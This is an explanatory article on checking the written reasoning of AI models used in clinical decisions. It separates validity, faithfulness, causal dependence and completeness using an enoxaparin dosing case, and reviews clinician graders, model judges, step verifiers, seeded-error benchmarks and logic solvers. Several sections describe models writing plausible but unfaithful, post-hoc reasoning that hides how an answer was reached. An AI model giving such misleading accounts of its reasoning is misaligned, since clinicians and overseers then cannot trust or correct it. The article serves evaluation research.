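# Checking the step-by-step reasoning of AI models used in high-stakes decisions

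## What step-by-step reasoning is and what can be checked about it

AI models that advise on diagnoses, drug doses and other consequential choices often show step-by-step reasoning for their answers. Checking this reasoning means finding out whether the steps are true and logical and, separately, whether the answer actually depends on them.

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces new text one fragment (a "token") at a time. Given a patient's record and a question, it can produce a diagnosis or a dose. Decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient and leaves the decision to them. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical models, defines a medical language model as any language model that does core work in a clinical workflow, including a general-purpose chatbot adapted for a hospital ward.

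A model's chain of thought ("the chain") is the series of steps it writes before or with its answer. Each step is usually a sentence or paragraph that makes one inference or states one fact. Early users had to ask for the steps with an instruction such as "think step by step". Reasoning models don't need that instruction because their developers train them to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, describes "internal reasoning tokens" that come before the response. OpenAI also lets users set how much its current models reason, and on some models they can turn reasoning off, so test results from one setting may not hold at another.

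### A dosing case

A man of 80 weighs 60 kg and has a fresh clot in a deep leg vein. His doctors plan to treat him at home with enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner that the kidneys remove from the body. His serum creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, is 2.0 mg/dL. The right dose depends on his creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function that doctors commonly estimate with the Cockcroft–Gault formula. As the National Kidney Foundation gives it, with age in years and weight in kilograms, the formula for a man is

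$$\text{clearance (mL/min)} = \frac{(140-\text{age})\times\text{weight}}{72\times\text{serum creatinine}} = \frac{(140-80)\times 60}{72\times 2.0} = 25.$$

The US drug label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection* (2026), sets the dose for a patient like this at 1 mg per kg every 12 hours, and lowers it to 1 mg per kg once daily when clearance is below 30 mL/min. He should therefore get 60 mg once a day instead of twice a day.

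If a model misreads the creatinine as 1.0, the formula gives 50 mL/min. The label recommends no dose change at that level, only frequent observation for bleeding, so the man receives twice the blood thinner he should. After the misreading, the model does the arithmetic and applies the label correctly.

Models may be prone to slips of this kind. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text and compared the words in reasoning chains that ended in right and wrong answers. Numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests were disproportionately common in the chains with wrong answers, even after the researchers excluded words copied from the input. This is only a correlation, and questions with many numbers may simply be harder.

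### Why a right answer is not enough

Suppose a model recommends the correct 60 mg once daily, but its chain includes the rule "patients over 75 receive enoxaparin once daily". No such rule exists. The label has a special dose for people aged 75 and over with one type of heart attack, but for other uses it has no adjustment for age unless kidney function is impaired. The next patient is also 80 and 60 kg, but has a creatinine of 1.0 and needs 60 mg twice daily. A model that applies the same rule gives him half that daily dose and under-treats his clot.

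A test that scores only final answers gives full marks for the first patient and does not detect the rule. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a medical chatbot's factually correct response can rest on spurious reasoning. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews a study in which 21 models worked through 29 standard cases. The models did best at the final diagnosis and at management, and worst at the early step of listing possible illnesses.

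But this argument assumes that the false rule about age influenced the model's answer. If the model reached its dose some other way, the next patient may be safe despite the false rule. Likewise, a correct sentence about kidney function would not protect him if the model didn't use it.

### Validity, faithfulness, causal dependence and completeness

A step is valid if it is true and follows from the case facts, medical knowledge and earlier steps. A reviewer can check this with the patient's record and a reference such as the drug label, without access to the model. In the misreading chain, "creatinine is 1.0" contradicts the record, while "clearance is 50" does follow from the step before it.

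Whether a reasoning step counts as an error can depend on the reference used to check it. The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* advocates replacing the formula with newer equations for dosing decisions. One of those, the 2021 CKD-EPI creatinine equation, puts the 80-year-old at about 33 mL/min before adjustment for body size, on the other side of the threshold. A checker who follows the foundation would object to the Cockcroft–Gault step, but one who follows the label would pass it, because the label states its threshold as creatinine clearance. Testers have to choose the reference before they count errors, and in this case it is the label with Cockcroft–Gault.

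A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They wrote before chains of thought were common, but the distinction still applies. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it.

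Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure only plausibility, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect how the system decided. Similarly, a physician panel that rates a model's chains as well reasoned has assessed their validity and plausibility, but not yet their faithfulness.

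The accuracy of a model's answers does not reliably show whether its chains of thought are faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scored chains for unfaithfulness across several datasets and models and found no consistent link between the scores and whether the answers were correct. Even so, researchers often assume that chains are faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument relied on the chain as a true account of the model's internal computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

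Barez and colleagues ask that a faithful chain identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combine, since no chain could list every internal computation. They also require sound logic, while conceding that a model can itself reason incorrectly. The definition of faithfulness is clearer without that requirement. If a model worked from an incorrect creatinine value of 1.0, a chain that shows this is faithful even though it is wrong, and it is very useful to whoever has to find the error.

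An answer causally depends on the written steps if changing them changes the answer; some papers call such steps "load-bearing". A model generates its answer from all the text before it, including both the patient's record and the written steps. Information from the record can reach the answer through the steps or directly, and if it does so directly, the answer may not depend on the steps. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer. These steps can still be entirely valid. On medical exam questions, Afolabi and colleagues found that only about one step in ten changed the answer when removed.

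A chain is complete if it mentions every factor that materially influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a written explanation is a compressed account, and that a chain which omits an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. It proposes a practical standard: the chain should give enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the model's prediction. A chain about a drug dose can meet that standard and still leave out a colleague's note that influenced the model's answer, which a clinician would want to know about.

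Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put related ideas into mathematical form. Write $P$ for the prompt (here, the record and the question), $C$ for the chain and $A$ for the answer. They require three things of a faithful chain:

- Sufficiency: $H(A \mid C)$ is low. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, so a reader of the chain alone could predict the answer.
- Completeness: $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the prompt still reveals about the answer once the reader has the chain, and it should be almost nothing.
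- Necessity: $A$ depends causally on $C$, which is causal dependence under another name.

None of these conditions implies another. A chain that ends "so 60 mg once daily" predicts the answer very well, regardless of what produced the dose. A model that gave every patient the same dose would trivially pass the completeness condition, because knowing the prompt would not help predict an answer that never varies. Necessity also has to be tested differently. Jia and colleagues point out that no transcript can reveal it, so a tester has to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes.

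Their completeness condition is weaker than the everyday definition in one respect, because a chain can meet it without mentioning everything that influenced the answer. Suppose a colleague's note reads "kidneys fine" and the model then writes "clearance is 50" without mentioning the note. If the note affects the answer only through that figure, the chain meets the condition, but the reader never learns where the 50 came from.

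Variants of the dosing chain show how the properties come apart.

| Chain for the 80-year-old | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 1.0, clearance 50, so 60 mg twice daily; the model really did work from 1.0 | Faithfulness, causal dependence | Validity |
| Creatinine 2.0, clearance 25, so 60 mg once daily; the answer stays put when a tester rewrites the steps to give 50 | Validity | Causal dependence |
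| The same correct steps, and the answer moves with them; a colleague's note also swayed the model, and the chain omits it | Validity, causal dependence | Completeness |
| "Over-75s receive enoxaparin once daily", in fluent clinical prose | Plausibility | Validity |

A chain can contradict itself and still reach the right answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, but later uses 13 to add up the perimeter. In the dosing case, a chain might put the clearance at 50 and then recommend once-daily dosing "because clearance is below 30". Anyone who followed the written steps literally would get a different dose from the one the model gave.

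### Two uses of a deliberate error

Take the correct dosing chain and change "creatinine 2.0" to "creatinine 1.0". A tester can use the altered line for two quite different experiments.

In the first experiment, the tester plants the error, called a seeded error, in a finished chain and gives the chain to a checker. The checker may be a pharmacist, another language model, or a step verifier, a model trained to score each step. Seeding errors this way measures how often the checker finds mistakes. Unaltered chains in the same batch show how often it objects to correct steps.

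Fault injection tests the model that does the reasoning by putting the error into its reasoning or inputs and observing the response. In one version, called forced continuation, the tester cuts the chain just after the altered line and makes the model continue from there. The model may ignore the error and still recommend 60 mg once daily (bypass), point out that the record shows 2.0 (correction), or follow the error and recommend 60 mg twice daily (propagation). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) contrasts this design with older experiments that cut a chain short or removed steps. Those experiments test whether the model needs its chain, whereas fault injection tests whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next.

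Testing whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning does not show how the model uses that reasoning, and vice versa. A pharmacist might catch every altered creatinine value in chains that had no effect on the model's answers, and a model might reliably correct errors in its own chain that the pharmacist would miss.

Where the tester inserts the fault also matters. If the tester changes only the chain, the record still shows 2.0, so the model has the information it needs to detect the fault. If the tester changes the record itself, 60 mg twice daily is the correct answer to the facts supplied, and scoring it as a failure would count the tester's edit as the model's error.

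### What a tester can see and change

A seeded-error test needs only a finished chain and someone to check it. The other tests depend on what the model's provider allows.

| Access | Checks it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation written after the answer | Validity and plausibility of the explanation | Editing it cannot affect an answer already given |
| Provider's summary of the chain | Validity of the summary; reruns with changed facts or a planted cue | An omission may come from the summary, not the chain |
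| Raw chain, to read | Validity of each step the model wrote; reruns as above | No test of what an altered step would do |
| Raw chain, to read and edit | Forced continuation and other changes to steps | Internal shortcuts stay hidden |
| The model's weights | All of the above, plus measurement of internal activity | Cost, and the limits of current methods |

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model and see everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw chain of thought from gpt-oss, a model with published weights, and notes that the company's hosted models do not offer this.

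Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that the reasoning text they see is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". A setting can withhold even the summary. *Extended thinking*, Amazon's documentation for customers who use Claude through AWS, says that a separate model writes the summary and that this model's instructions may change. It directs customers who want the full output of Claude 4 models to their account team. A false statement in a summary may therefore be the summarizer's error, and a step missing from the summary may be present in the raw chain of thought. Checking the summary is still worthwhile because it may be the only reasoning a clinician sees.

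An outside tester who sees only a summary of the reasoning is also limited in what they can alter. The interface returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, so the tester cannot rewrite a step. The tester also cannot keep the reasoning fixed and change the patient's creatinine, because Anthropic's interface returns an error if the reasoning is sent back with a prompt, tools or messages other than those that produced it. Developers can choose to have the reasoning removed from such a request, but then the model answers without it. The tester can only change the record, run the model again from the start and compare answers, or run a hint test, which plants a cue to an answer and checks whether the model's output mentions the cue when the model follows it.

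An explanation that the model writes after its answer is less useful for checking its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which a text generator, trained on explanations written by people, explains a decision made by another component. They note that this training favours plausible explanations but does not guarantee faithful ones. A chatbot's reply to "why did you choose that dose?" deserves the same caution.

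A tester who has the model's weights can examine more than the text. Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer is to each token, then compare the chain's share of that sensitivity with the prompt's. According to Barez and colleagues, a careful reader can spot a chain that contradicts itself, and rerunning the model with planted cues can reveal that a cue determined the answer, but a memorized shortcut behind a coherent chain shows up only in the model's internals. They add that the methods that examine those internals in fine detail are often the hardest to scale.

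## Checking whether each step is true and follows from the last

A validity checker takes the finished chain of reasoning, the facts of the case and a reference for what counts as correct, and returns a verdict on each step or a score for the whole chain. The checker can be a clinician, another language model, a step verifier or an ordinary computer program.

### Clinicians with a scoring scheme

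Clinicians grade a chain of reasoning using the patient's record and a scoring scheme that lists errors to look for or qualities to rate. Many schemes borrow their categories from research on how doctors make mistakes. Anchoring bias, for example, means relying on early information after later findings contradict it. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* describes a patient with known epilepsy who collapses. The heart tracing shows complete heart block, but the model still attributes the collapse to a seizure. Confirmation bias means favouring evidence that supports a diagnosis already made. When applied to a model, these terms describe a pattern in its text, and the cause may be quite different from that of a doctor's error.

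The scheme also has to specify which facts graders can use to judge a step. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) graded the severity of each error from low to critical and judged it by what the model knew at that point, not by the complete case. Without such a rule, a grader who knows the final diagnosis could mark a sensible early guess as a mistake.

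Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) used this kind of grading in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* to test whether faulty reasoning is associated with bad advice. They gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, real notes about cancer patients and asked it to extract facts, analyse them or recommend care, reasoning step by step each time. Two annotators read 150 responses, marked the first departure from valid clinical reasoning in each, and developed a scheme of nine error types. The researchers then applied the scheme to 600 responses about breast and pancreatic cancer and 822 about prostate cancer. For the prostate cases, they removed the doctor's assessment and plan from the notes.

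The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.85 and 0.89. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of its interpretations. Of those errors, 85.4% were reasoning errors, such as a false association or a missing step, and the rest were comprehension errors.

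Two blinded clinicians also rated how 487 treatment and testing recommendations would likely affect patients, and compared them with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres. Recommendations with reasoning errors had significantly lower ratings and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring bias and outright omissions were especially common among the potentially harmful recommendations.

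The study's design may account for part of this link. Each response ended with the recommendation, so annotators who saw inappropriate advice had good reason to mark an error somewhere in the response. The study therefore shows that flawed reasoning and bad advice occur together, but not that the reasoning caused the advice. Kenaston and colleagues also tested only one model and did not compare its errors with those of clinicians reading the same notes.

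Raters in other studies have agreed much less. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) tested four models on nine published kidney cases. Each case unfolded in three stages, and the models answered nine questions about it, which ranged from summarizing the patient to planning for a sudden deterioration. Four nephrologists scored every answer as incorrect (0), reasonable but suboptimal (1) or correct (2), without knowing which model had written it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and Llama 4 Maverick worst. All the models were better at summarizing the case and updating the diagnosis after test results than at listing the first possible diagnoses and planning treatment.

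The intraclass correlation in that study was only 0.36. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between answers, as opposed to differences between raters and noise. The 0.36 applies to the average of all four nephrologists' scores. The standard conversion to a single rater gives

$$\frac{0.36}{4 - 3 \times 0.36} \approx 0.12,$$

so one nephrologist's score would be a very poor guide to which answer was better. Low values can also arise when the answers barely differ in quality, but a hospital that wants to choose between similar models has the same problem.

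*Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger blinded study with 200 cases from a fertility clinic. The researchers gave the model DeepSeek-R1 each patient's data and the clinic's actual diagnosis and treatment plan, and asked it to write the reasoning that connects them. They tested three conditions: no examples, five randomly chosen examples with brief reasoning, and six detailed examples that physicians had selected to cover the main treatments. Two senior clinicians rated logic, use of key information and clinical accuracy from 1 to 5. The selected examples raised the average clinical accuracy score from 3.85 to 4.18, while the random examples did not change it significantly.

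The two clinicians' ratings were within one point of each other at least 88% of the time. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most ratings were 4 or 5, which are only one point apart.

One of the fertility cases shows why the grader needs to be a specialist. Both partners carried a harmful gene variant, so the clinic planned to test their embryos. Without the selected examples, the model reasoned that conventional IVF would be enough because the man's semen was normal. But the genetic test requires doctors to inject a sperm into each egg, since DNA contamination could otherwise spoil the result. The model's inference would be reasonable for many couples, and a non-specialist would probably accept it.

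The choice of which reasoning chains to grade also matters. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, gave DeepSeek R1 100 medical exam questions and had a clinician analyse its reasoning on the seven it got wrong. This can help explain the wrong answers, but it cannot reveal bad reasoning behind the 93 right ones, such as a false rule about age that happens to give the correct dose.

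Expert grading is also slow. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' records, or about seven minutes per statement.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that receives the question, the chain and grading instructions, and returns a score or a list of errors. It is much cheaper than a clinician, but it can be almost useless when its instructions contain only a scoring scheme. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same scheme as their two clinicians. Its average ratings for all three sets of chains fell between 3.96 and 4.00, so it missed the differences the clinicians had found.

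Judges do much better when they have an expert's reasoning to compare with. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a new benchmark, MedThink-Bench. It has 500 difficult medical questions, each with a step-by-step rationale from medical experts. Two physicians annotated each question and a third settled disagreements. Twelve models answered the questions with written reasoning.

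The judge, usually GPT-4o-mini, takes one expert step at a time and decides whether the model's rationale supports it. The score for a question is

$$R = \frac{\text{number of expert steps the rationale supports}}{\text{number of expert steps}}.$$

In the comparison condition, the judge had the correct answer but no expert rationale, and had to estimate how many steps the question required. Medical professionals graded the same rationales as the judge.

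With the expert steps, the judge's scores correlated with the professionals' at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model. Without them, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.27, and the judge was far too generous. For example, the professionals gave Med42-70B, the weakest model, an average of 0.453, while the judge gave it 0.482 with the expert steps and 0.823 without them. GPT-4o-mini graded the benchmark in 52 minutes for about 80 cents, while the professionals took roughly 62 hours.

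The score counts only the expert's steps, so a chain can include all of them, add a false one and still score 1. In the enoxaparin case, a model could calculate the clearance correctly, apply the label, and then wrongly add that everyone over 75 should have the once-daily dose, without lowering its score. The score can also be low when a model solves the problem correctly by a different route.

It also gives every expert step the same weight. Jiang and colleagues review a study in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria in clinicians' checklists but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-critical ones. A plain average would hide much of that gap. They recommend capping the total score when a response misses a safety-critical item, however good the rest of it is.

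A low reasoning score may also reflect a short explanation. OpenAI's o3 answered 69.2% of the MedThink-Bench questions correctly and MedGemma-27B 38.4%, but MedGemma had the higher reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy and reasoning quality can diverge. That is plausible, but OpenAI does not release o3's raw chain of thought, and the judge could give credit only for steps in the response.

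The judge made mistakes even with the expert steps. On average, the professionals agreed with about 85% of the steps it credited, and it credited about 84% of the steps they credited. In one case it credited a line of reasoning that the model had considered and later rejected. Very small judge models also gave scores that were too high, rating one model's rationales at 0.70 to 0.89, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 from larger judges.

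Correlation can make a judge look better than it is, since a judge that always scored 0.2 too high would correlate perfectly with the experts. Raw agreement can also overstate a judge's quality. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it has to find. Genovese and colleagues review a study in which five models judged answers to patients' medical questions. The judges' average accuracy was 97.6% on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but 68.2% on whether it left something out. Naming the type of error is difficult too. When Kenaston and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify GPT-4's flawed responses, it matched the human label for 26% of them, and for 44% when asked about each error type separately. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need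 to repeat the comparison with clinicians before relying on one.

### Step verifiers

A step verifier reads the question $q$ and the chain up to step $i$, and returns the probability that this step is correct:

$$p_i = P(\text{step } i \text{ is correct} \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_i).$$

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used human labels for the steps of mathematics solutions and made the method prominent. Medical verifiers have since used the same basic design.

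A user who wants one score for the whole chain has to combine the step scores, and the choice of method can change the verdict:

| Scores for eight steps | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Seven at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

Averaging the step scores can hide a single disastrous step. Taking the minimum exposes that step but misses the combined effect of many small doubts. Multiplying the scores captures that effect, and the product equals the probability that the whole chain is correct if each score is an accurate probability that its step is correct given that the earlier steps are. However, the product penalizes longer chains even when their individual steps score just as well. Thirty steps at 0.97 have a product of only 0.40.

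The harder problem is getting labels to train on. *GroundedPRM* reviews the usual sources. Human labels are expensive, and labels from language models can contain invented facts. A third method has a model finish the chain many times from a given step, then rates the step by how often the final answer is right. This method credits any step that leads to a correct answer, even if the step is false. The false rule about patients over 75 would get a high rating in the case of the 80-year-old with poor kidneys, because it leads to the correct once-daily dose.

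A small verifier may also lack the medical knowledge to check a step that depends on a drug label or guideline. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by retrieving passages from clinical guidelines and medical literature. Its verifier takes the question, the steps and the retrieved passages as input, and uses the passages to score each step. When a model generates several chains for the same question, the scores help to select an answer.

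Med-PRM improved the accuracy of base models by up to 13.5% across medical tests. Combined with a strong medical model, it exceeded 80% on MedQA, a set of US-style medical exam questions, using models with only 8 billion parameters. These results show that the scores are useful for choosing answers, but not how often the verifier finds a wrong step, because a selection method can pick the right answer without locating any particular error. Retrieval can also fail by returning an outdated guideline or a passage about a different type of patient.

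### How MedPRMBench tests verifiers

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, tested error detection directly with seeded errors. Their test set has 6,500 medical questions, each with one correct chain and one corrupted chain, and labels for all 113,910 steps. A separate set of 6,870 questions is available for training. The errors come in 14 types:

| Group | Error type | How the builders plant it |
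|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundancy | Insert an unnecessary step |
| | Circular logic | Insert a circular argument |
| Soundness | Unsound evidence | Replace a medical fact |
| | Inconsistent steps | Introduce a contradiction |
| | Ignored context | Disregard the patient's circumstances |
| | Overconfidence | Insert an overconfident claim |
| | Missed safety check | Remove a safety check |
| | Ungrounded information | Invent a finding or other entity |
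| | Wrong trajectory | Reverse the order of causes or events |
| Sensitivity | Missing prerequisite | Delete a step that later steps need |
| | Distraction | Insert a distracting detail |
| | Dismissed alternatives | Reject other acceptable solutions |
| | Wrong quantity | Alter a number |
| | Narrow differential | Shorten the list of possible diagnoses |

To plant these errors in a controlled way, Zheng and colleagues first turn each correct chain into a "blueprint" that maps how the evidence leads to the conclusion and marks the steps that matter for safety and those that later steps require. They then choose one to three error types that suit the case. Three language models take turns writing the corrupted versions, and a program compares the texts to confirm which steps changed. The final corrupted chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong. One chain contains an invented result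 for a tumour marker blood test at step 5, uses it again in steps 8 and 9, and still reaches the correct diagnosis.

Eighty-six physicians then reviewed the chains. In a blinded subset, two physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps, with a kappa of 0.69. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only when at least two of three language models supported it, and excluded the 1,600 candidates that failed this vote. The vote probably removed some mistaken corrections, but it may also have removed errors that physicians can detect and models can't, which would make the benchmark easier for models than real chains are.

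The main measure, PRMScore, gives equal weight to finding wrong steps and recognizing correct ones:

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{wrong}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{correct}}$$

Each F1 combines precision (the share of the checker's labels of that kind that are right) with recall (the share of steps of that kind that it finds). Zheng and colleagues compared general models prompted to act as critics, the published Med-PRM verifier, and a verifier they trained from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

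| Checker | Wrong steps found | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 79.0% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 82.5% | 73.7 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 56.1 |
| Meditron3-8B, prompted | 9.7% | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 85.7% | 39.0 |

QwQ-32B found more of the wrong steps than any other model in this table, but it accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps in the same chains, so its alarms were of little use for telling wrong steps from correct ones. Meditron3-8B accepted 96.4% of correct steps but missed nearly all the errors. Med-PRM found many errors but also raised frequent false alarms. The specially trained verifier accepted 95.2% of correct steps in corrupted chains and raised an alarm in only 2.0% of entirely correct chains. However, it had an advantage because its training examples were built the same way as the test.

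That verifier was much better at finding things added or altered than things left out. It found 97.5% of wrong quantities and 95.5% of distractions, but only 53.4% of missing prerequisites and 68.8% of missed safety checks. This makes sense, since a wrong number appears in the text, but a verifier can notice a missing allergy check only if it knows the case required one. Adding training examples with missed safety checks raised detection of that error by 20 points and slightly increased false alarms.

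Skill at checking mathematics did not carry over well to medicine, where the best mathematics verifier in the comparison found only 31.7% of the wrong steps. The scores also helped only a little in choosing answers. When Zheng and colleagues used their verifier to weight a vote among 64 chains, accuracy rose by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points over an ordinary majority vote. Picking the single chain with the best score did worse than the vote in five of six comparisons.

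A more basic limitation is that all the errors in the corrupted chains were inserted deliberately. In Wang (2025), a verifier for clinical notes distinguished reference notes from versions containing errors with 98.8% accuracy, but chose the note that physicians preferred only 56.2% of the time. These tasks are not equivalent, since preference depends on more than errors. Still, a high score on planted errors is not enough to predict how well a verifier will detect the errors that models make unprompted.

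### Rules and logic solvers

Some steps can be checked without a trained judge. In the enoxaparin case, a short program can take the age, weight and creatinine from the record, recompute the clearance as 25 mL/min, and compare it with the figure in the chain. If the chain gives 50, the program flags the error every time and can display the calculation. It can also check that a clearance below 30 is matched with a once-daily dose.

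Such a program fails mainly because of problems with its inputs. The record may contain two creatinine values from different days, or give the value as 177 µmol/L, which equals 2.0 mg/dL. A program that read 177 as mg/dL would calculate a clearance of about 0.3 mL/min. The program also checks only the rules written into it, so without a rule about allergies, it would approve the dose for a patient who is dangerously allergic to the drug.

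Rules can check more than arithmetic when a guideline sets out the steps of a decision. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies them to risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers follow a fixed procedure to judge how far the design of a medical study could have distorted its results. Programs check each intermediate decision, and the researchers use these checks to train the model. This raised F1 by up to 6.5% compared with training that checked only the final label. Few bedside decisions have such a complete procedure.

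Logic-based checking tries to handle reasoning that has no ready-made program. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, use a language model to translate each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The model also identifies the premises that the step relies on, which may come from the source text, earlier steps or common knowledge. The dosing step might become:

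$$\forall x\,(\text{Clearance}(x) < 30 \rightarrow \text{OnceDaily}(x))$$

$$\text{Clearance}(\text{patient}) = 25$$

$$\therefore\ \text{OnceDaily}(\text{patient})$$

The first line means that anyone with a clearance below 30 should have the once-daily dose. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, then searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If none exists, the conclusion follows. The solver also detects whether the step contradicts what came before.

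A solver cannot check whether the premises are true. If the first line were changed to "anyone over 75 should have the once-daily dose" and a line were added giving the patient's age as 80, the conclusion would follow logically even if the new rule were wrong. VeriCoT therefore also keeps each premise in ordinary language, so that a person or another model can look for its source. The logical part of the check is exact, but whoever judges the premises can still make mistakes.

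Translation is the other weak point, because a language model does it and a mistake can make a bad step pass or a good one fail. A note might contain "renal function markedly reduced" where the rule refers to clearance below 30. A strict solver treats these as unrelated unless something connects them. *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2026) combines a logical reasoner with a model that estimates whether one phrase implies another. This handles varied wording better, but makes the check depend on a fallible model again.

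Later systems formalize more of the chain. *VeryTrace* states which steps depend on which and turns calculations into expressions a computer can run. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues) also estimates which facts in the source text the model relied on while writing each step. This addresses faithfulness, which a purely logical check does not cover.

Much of medicine is hard to put into formal logic, even for an accurate translator, because clinical inferences are often matters of probability. A fever and a cough suggest pneumonia but do not entail it. The premise "everyone with a fever and a cough has pneumonia" is false, and weakening it to "some do" means it no longer supports the conclusion. Phrases such as "consider reducing" and "unless clinically indicated" are also hard to translate. Solvers therefore suit the parts of a chain that apply definite rules, such as dose limits,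 contraindications and eligibility criteria, and a clinician or a model judge has to assess the rest.

### How many alarms are real

A checker that performs well in a test may still produce mostly false alarms in use, because most steps in real chains may be correct. Suppose that 2% of steps are wrong. The checker has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the wrong steps, and 95% specificity, meaning that it passes 95% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps:

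| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct steps | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are real. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a chain of eight correct steps is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. A clinician who gets false alarms on about a third of correct chains may soon stop reading the alarms.

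The same checker would score far better on a benchmark with many errors. About a third of the steps in MedPRMBench's corrupted chains are wrong, and at that rate roughly 90% of the checker's alarms would be real. A developer who reports precision from such a test should therefore also estimate how common errors are in the chains clinicians will see.

In this example, raising specificity helps more than raising sensitivity. Raising specificity to 99% would make 65% of the alarms real, while raising sensitivity to 100% would make only 29% real. False alarms may also cluster in chains that contain an error. Zheng and colleagues' verifier wrongly flagged 4.8% of correct steps in corrupted chains, close to the 5% in the example, but it raised an alarm in only 2.0% of entirely correct chains. Many of its false alarms were therefore in chains that did contain an error, which makes them less of a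 nuisance to someone who rereads the whole chain.

False alarms can do harm if someone acts on them. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports on a study of models that look for errors in cancer patients' documents. It lists inappropriate corrections among the remaining concerns, particularly in cases that need fine clinical judgement. For example, a checker that wrongly raises a properly reduced dose could cause an overdose.

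### Valid steps that did not produce the answer

Even if a checker with perfect sensitivity and specificity approved every step of the enoxaparin chain, the model could still have chosen the dose for another reason, such as a similar case in its training data, and written the kidney calculation to fit.

The fertility study contains 200 cases of this kind by design. DeepSeek-R1 received the clinic's treatment plan before it wrote any reasoning, so its chains could not have produced the plan. The two senior clinicians still gave the best set of chains an average of 4.56 out of 5 for logic. They may well have been right, since sound reasons can support a decision that someone had already made on other grounds.

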